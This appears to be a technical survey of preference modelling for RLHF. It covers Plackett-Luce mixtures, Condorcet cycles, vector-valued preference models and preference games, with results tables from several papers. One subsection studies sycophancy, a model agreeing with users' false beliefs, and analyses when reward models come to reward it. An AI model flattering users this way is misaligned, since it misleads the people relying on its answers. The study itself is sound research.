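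Besides speeding this up, longer rankings can distinguish populations that produce identical data when rankings are short. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. In one population, half the people rank them ABCD and half BADC. In another, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. If people rank only two or three of the responses, both populations produce the same data. Only rankings of all four show the difference, which is whether people who put A above B also put C above D.

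Li and colleagues adapt a more general result from Zhao and others (2016) to show that a mixture of k Plackett-Luce models, one for each group, can't be recovered from rankings of m responses if m is at most 2k − 1. Pairwise comparisons are therefore not enough even for two groups, which need rankings of at least four responses, while four groups need at least eight.

This limit applies when each ranking could come from anyone. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Chidambaram and others on what several answers from the same person add. If A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other, everyone may be indifferent, or half the population may strongly prefer A and the other half B. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. If each person could judge the pair twice, independently, indifferent people would repeat their answer half the time, while people who choose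 their favorite 99% of the time would repeat it 98% of the time.

The difference matters to a developer who cares about fairness as well as the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first is better under a rule that favours broad approval. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one comparison per annotator isn't enough to support that choice. Two per annotator are enough to identify the mix of types, under mild conditions on how utilities depend on known features. The correlated probit similarly requires more than pairs.

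### MoPLEx

Li and colleagues' method, MoPLEx, fits a mixture of Plackett-Luce models to language model data in three steps:

1. Lengthen each ranking. The base model writes extra responses, which go below all the ranked ones in no particular order.
2. Estimate most of the scores cheaply. The method computes exact scores for a few anchor responses and uses their gradients to approximate the rest.
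3. Fit the groups by expectation-maximisation, with a small set of additional weights for each group on top of a shared language model.

They tested it with Qwen-3-0.6B on two datasets. UltraFeedback has rankings of four responses on each of four criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, and they treated each criterion as a group. They kept only the prompts on which the criteria gave different rankings, which left 3,612 rankings for training. Persona has pairwise comparisons, of which they used 1,905 from 12 demographic profiles. Clustering accuracy measures how often a method assigns a ranking to the right group, and ranking accuracy measures how often it orders a pair of responses correctly. MiCRo, MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO fit mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, while DPO and LiPO fit a single model.

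| Method | Clustering, UltraFeedback | Clustering, Persona | Ranking, UltraFeedback | Ranking, Persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | – | – | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| LiPO | – | – | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 19.6% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

Random guessing among four equally likely groups would be right 25% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry mixtures learned almost nothing about the groups in UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues report average improvements of 43.7% in clustering and 15.2% in ranking, both of which are percentage points over the best baseline. The clustering figure is for UltraFeedback alone, and the gain on Persona was 37.5 points.

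A single set of scores can fit one criterion well at the expense of another. LiPO, a single model, ordered 74.5% of pairs correctly on truthfulness, compared with 70.5% for MoPLEx. On honesty, LiPO ordered only 58.8% correctly, compared with 73.0% for MoPLEx.

The method's ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback was 75.0%. It fell to 65.5% with one group instead of four, to 70.7% without the extra responses, and to 71.6% with Bradley-Terry pairs in place of Plackett-Luce. The last two drops are not much larger than the spread of about 3 points across three seeds. Computing every score exactly raised accuracy only to 75.6%, while the approximation cut memory use by up to a factor of three.

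The theory behind the added responses is less convincing than the results. Li and colleagues prove that adding at least k responses makes the groups recoverable if the added responses have distinct scores within each group. But the proof concerns rankings in which any response, including an added one, can rank near the top. In the training data, the method always puts the added responses last, so they contain no information about what different annotators want. They may help by giving each group's model clear examples of worse answers. The researchers checked the placement with separate ranking models, which scored more than 81% of the added responses below the existing ones.

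### Using more than one score

A mixture gives each response several scores, and the developer has to decide how to use them. Halpern and colleagues list options such as choosing the model that matches a user's stated preferences, showing several answers, or sampling from the groups in proportion to their size.

Xiao and colleagues propose that if 60% of people prefer one response and 40% another, a policy should produce the two in that ratio. They prove that with three or more responses, a distribution over them can match every pairwise rate only if the pooled preferences follow Bradley-Terry. No distribution matches all the pairwise rates for the colours.

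Showing each user several answers avoids part of the conflict. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) let the policy write k responses and count a win if the user prefers at least one of them to a rival policy's single response. Their results cover populations where each person has a fixed ranking and mixtures of Plackett-Luce types. They show that the best win rate any method can guarantee is k/(k + 1), or 75% with three responses, and that a policy can reach it by sampling its responses independently. The policy has to be trained for this, because one that always answers "blue" gains nothing from three attempts when the two people who prefer red would still choose a rival that offers it.

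## What happens when preferences form a cycle?

A reward model with one score per response always implies an order, but a group of people may not have one. Suppose three people rank three responses:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in the late 18th century.

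One judge can also produce a cycle by deciding different pairs on different features. Suppose A scores 90 for accuracy and has 300 words, B scores 85 and has 200, and C scores 80 and has 100. The judge picks the more accurate answer unless the gap is less than eight points, in which case the judge picks the shorter one. B beats A and C beats B because each gap is only five points and the winner is shorter. But A beats C because it is ten points more accurate.

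### Why no single score can fit

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward model give a higher score to whichever of two responses a majority prefers. In the example, r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A), which is impossible. The argument doesn't depend on a link function, so it applies equally to the logistic, normal and linear curves. A larger network or more data wouldn't remove the contradiction either.

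Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if there are no ties or cycles, some set of scores puts every pair in the majority's order. Checking groups of three is enough to rule out cycles, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

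Even when preferences don't form a cycle, scores can rank the options correctly but give the wrong probabilities, as they did for the population in which half the people were indifferent.

### What Bradley-Terry learns anyway

In the three-person example, every response wins half of its comparisons. Bradley-Terry therefore gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although one response in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. The problem is hard to see in the training loss, which averages 0.693 per comparison, against 0.637 for a model that predicts the true rates.

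An uneven cycle can do more harm. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. If every pair appears equally often, the fitted scores are 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B:

| Comparison | Observed | Fitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A beats B | 90% | 70% |
| B beats C | 60% | 40% |
| C beats A | 60% | 40% |

The fitted order, A then C then B, agrees with only one of the three majorities, while the order A, B, C would have agreed with two. Bradley-Terry matches each response's total wins, so A ranks first because its large win over B outweighs its narrow loss to C. With β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the KL-regularised policy would produce A about 65 times as often as C, although 60% of people prefer C to A.

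### A counterexample about sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) ask when a reward model will learn to reward sycophancy. They summarise the raw preferences as the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one, taken over the responses the base model would write. If Bradley-Terry describes the preferences exactly, a positive average means that agreeing responses get higher scores than correcting ones on average.

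To show that this can fail when Bradley-Terry doesn't hold, they construct four responses to one prompt:

| Response | Stance | Base model's probability | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | Agrees | 10% | −0.274 |
| b | Agrees | 50% | 0.024 |
| c | Corrects | 30% | 0.145 |
| d | Corrects | 10% | −0.281 |

The preferences form a cycle: c beats b 64.4% of the time, b beats d 98.0% and d beats c 94.4%. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, but agreeing responses have an average fitted score 0.066 lower than correcting responses. Under these scores, the KL-regularised policy would agree with the user less often than the base model does, with agreement falling from 60% to 58% at β = 1 and to 33% at β = 0.1.

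The positive average comes entirely from b's 98% win rate over d. In the other three comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response, the correcting response wins more often. Log-odds grow without limit as a win rate approaches 100%, so this one pair outweighs the other three. The fitted scores can't reproduce the 98% rate because they also have to account for d's wins over c, and they predict that b beats d only 58% of the time.

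Summarising these mixed comparisons by win rate would not have conflicted with the fit, because agreeing responses win about 48% of them, which also slightly favours correction. The disagreement is therefore about how much a near-unanimous preference should count.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the log-odds average does predict the sign of the score gap if the average exceeds a threshold that depends on the size of the fit's errors. In this example the threshold is about 8.8, far above 0.316, because the theorem is weak when any win rate is close to 0% or 100%. They chose the numbers to prove a point, so the example doesn't show how often real preferences behave this way.

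### How common are cycles?

Much of the evidence about people comes from voting. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, looked for cycles in 10,354 of its nonpolitical polls. He found them in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. The rate was 0.7% among 883 three-candidate contests constructed from real election ballots, each with at least 350 voters. A database of 189 ranked elections in the United States from 2004 to 2022 contains one cycle. A summary of 37 earlier studies gives a higher rate, 25 cycles in 265 elections, but researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle.

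Cycles become much rarer as the number of votes rises, which suggests that many cycles in small polls are sampling noise. Noise is a bigger problem in preference datasets with one label per pair. If three responses are equally good and a different person judges each pair, the labels form a cycle 25% of the time. With worths of 3, 2 and 1, the labels still form a cycle 20% of the time, although the population has a clear order. The number of cycles in such a dataset is therefore weak evidence of whether people's preferences are cyclic.

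Repeated judgements of each pair can separate a true cycle from noise, but a cycle is only as certain as its narrowest majority. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, one majority in the cycle was 11,370 to 11,322. That lead of 48 would decide a two-candidate election, but if the voters were a random sample of annotators, it would be only a third of its standard error. With 100 judgements per pair, a true win rate of 67% would be more than three standard errors above one half, while a rate of 55% would be only one.

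AI judges can also produce a false cycle that more labels won't remove. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that when a language model reads two responses together, their order affects its prediction. Suppose a judge finds A, B and C equally good but picks the response it reads first 60% of the time. If A always comes before B, B before C and C before A, the judge will appear to have a stable cycle. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the effect. The voting figures don't measure how often AI judges produce cycles, and AI judges' errors may differ from people's.

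### Are cycles inevitable with enough responses?

Liu and colleagues prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that at least three labellers each have a strict ranking of all n responses and that the rankings are independent. The result holds if every ranking is equally likely, or if all the rankings follow one Plackett-Luce model whose worths stay between two fixed limits. In either case, the probability that no cycle exists is at most c₁ · exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

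With three labellers and all rankings equally likely, any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, which form cycles independently, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 300 responses, this lower bound rises to about 99.7%.

Under the theorem, however, a single cycle anywhere counts as a failure. On average, only one in 18 groups of three responses forms a cycle, whether there are 30 responses or 300, so scores could still agree with most of the majority's preferences.

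The cycles also come from the small number of labellers. When rankings follow one Plackett-Luce model, the population's pairwise win rates follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so they contain no cycles. For three items with worths of 3, 2 and 1, a panel of three labellers produces a cycle one time in 30, while a panel of 101 does so less than one time in 1,000. When every ranking is equally likely, the population is evenly split on every pair, so it has no majority preferences.

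Liu and colleagues conclude that no reward model can fully capture human preferences. This conclusion holds for populations with lasting cycles, such as one split equally among the three rankings at the start of this section. Their probability theorem doesn't show that such populations are common, because it assumes that everyone's ranking comes from the same distribution.

### Replacing the score with a vector

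Zhang and colleagues' general preference model can represent cycles because it gives each response a vector instead of a single score. In two dimensions, if response i has the vector (xᵢ, yᵢ), the log-odds that i beats j are

s(i, j) = yᵢxⱼ − xᵢyⱼ.

Swapping i and j changes only the sign of s(i, j), a property called skew symmetry. The two win probabilities therefore add up to one, and the order of presentation can't affect them. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every x is 1 and y is the score, since s(i, j) is then yᵢ − yⱼ.

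If all the vectors have length 1, s(i, j) is the sine of the angle from j to i. Rock-paper-scissors needs three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart:

| Option | x | y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| Scissors | −0.5 | −0.866 |

For paper against rock, s = 0.866 × 1 − (−0.5) × 0 = 0.866, so paper wins 70% of the time. Scissors against paper and rock against scissors give the same value. The model also learns a scale for each prompt and multiplies s by it. A scale of 0.8 gives the two-thirds majorities of the three-person example, and a scale of 5.3 raises the win rate to 99%.

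With more dimensions, the model adds up the results from several such planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2n dimensions can reproduce any set of pairwise log-odds among n responses. The network still processes each response only once, so ten responses take ten passes, whereas a model that processes responses in pairs needs at least 45.

To test the model, Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback's ratings on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. The general model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry got between 50.0% and 62.9% right. On three of the four sets, Bradley-Terry did better than random guessing, which the abstract compares it to. Any ranking gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so Bradley-Terry could score at most 67% if all three appear equally often. The test comparisons also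 came from the training dataset, so the result shows that the general model can represent these cycles, but not how well it handles new prompts.

On the original RewardBench, the general model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with Gemma-2B-it and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These gains aren't evidence of cycles, because RewardBench compares one good response with one bad one for each prompt, and a single score can order any one pair correctly.

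Policies trained on the general model's preferences had a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than those trained on Bradley-Terry scores in all 12 matched comparisons. Their length-adjusted win rate was lower in 10 of the 12. Their answers were longer, so the raw gains may mostly reflect length.

### Separating the order from the cycle

The two-dimensional model cannot represent a response that beats all three members of a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Each response is a vector, and it beats the vectors that lie less than half a turn clockwise from it. Rock, paper and scissors are spread around the whole circle, so no fourth vector can beat all three. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that four dimensions are enough to represent some cycles together with a dominant response, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle to which a dominant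 response cannot be added.

Their model adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + cyclic part.

In the uneven cycle, the log-odds are 2.20 for A over B and 0.41 for both B over C and C over A. Each response's score is the average of its log-odds against all three responses, counting zero against itself, which gives 0.60 for A, 0 for C and −0.60 for B. Subtracting the score gaps from the log-odds leaves a cycle of equal strength, with 1.00 for A over B, B over C and C over A. For A over B, the score gap of 1.20 and the cyclic part of 1.00 add up to the original 2.20. A response with a high enough score beats every other response despite the cycle. If the cyclic part never exceeds 1, a response that scores 2 above the others beats each of them at least 73% of the time.

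Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same data and tested them on RewardBench 2:

| Model | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General model, 2 dimensions | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General model, 4 dimensions | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Score plus 2 dimensions | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Score plus 4 dimensions | 57.1% | 70.7% |

The combined model beat the best alternative by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. Design details mattered almost as much. Allowing vectors of any length raised the Llama model with four extra dimensions to 71.3%, higher than every version in the table. The general model without a separate score was no better than Bradley-Terry on Llama.

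The split is also less clean in practice, because it requires the vectors to average zero and in one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ordinary differences in quality. The size of the cyclic part therefore can't measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

Policy training starts with more weight on the scores and gradually brings in the cyclic part. The formula gives the scores a weight of 2 and the cyclic part 0 in the first round, and 1.58 and 0.42 in the third. Although the method was designed for cycles, it relies mostly on the scores throughout. With Gemma as the preference model, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard after three rounds was 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for a Bradley-Terry model with a standard training method.

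### Training without scores

A developer can also train a policy without scores, as a player in a preference game. Two policies each write a response, a preference model estimates which one people would prefer, and each policy is trained to maximise its chance of winning. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) describes the equilibrium when both policies also have a KL penalty. Each response's log-probability equals its log-probability under the reference model, plus its average win rate against the equilibrium policy divided by β, plus a constant. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) has a solution of the same form but uses a fixed opponent. Here the game is symmetric, so one policy can train by playing against itself. Without the penalty, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery from the experiment with colours. For rock-paper-scissors,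 it plays each option a third of the time. For the uneven cycle, it produces C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth each, and no rival can beat it more than half the time. A policy that always produced A, which has the highest Bradley-Terry score, would lose to C 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium always produces the same response if and only if a majority prefers that response to each of the others. A majority of 51% is enough, so a preference game doesn't always preserve minority preferences.

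### The case for keeping scores

Scoring each response takes fewer parameters than setting a separate win rate for each pair, which lets a learner predict comparisons that nobody has made. If every pairwise win rate can take any value, knowing that A beats B and B beats C doesn't help predict whether A beats C. The general model in two dimensions has about two parameters per response, so it still generalises, but it has to learn from data whether preferences are transitive, while transitivity is built into a single-score model.

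A developer also needs an order to pick the best of several responses. In a cycle, the winner can depend on which responses are compared first. If rock plays paper and the winner plays scissors, scissors wins, and so does any option that sits out the first match. Averaging each response's results against the others avoids this, but it turns the vectors back into one number per response. Zhang and colleagues do this when they train a policy, averaging each response's log-odds of beating other responses from the same policy. The number then depends on the policy's other responses, whereas a Bradley-Terry score stays fixed once the reward model has been trained.

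When cycles are rare, using scores reduces accuracy only slightly. A cycle in which each option beats the next by a two-thirds majority adds 0.057 to the Bradley-Terry loss per comparison. If 1% of comparisons belonged to such cycles, the average loss would rise by less than 0.001. The harm would be concentrated on the prompts where the cycles occur, so an average over the whole dataset would hardly show it.
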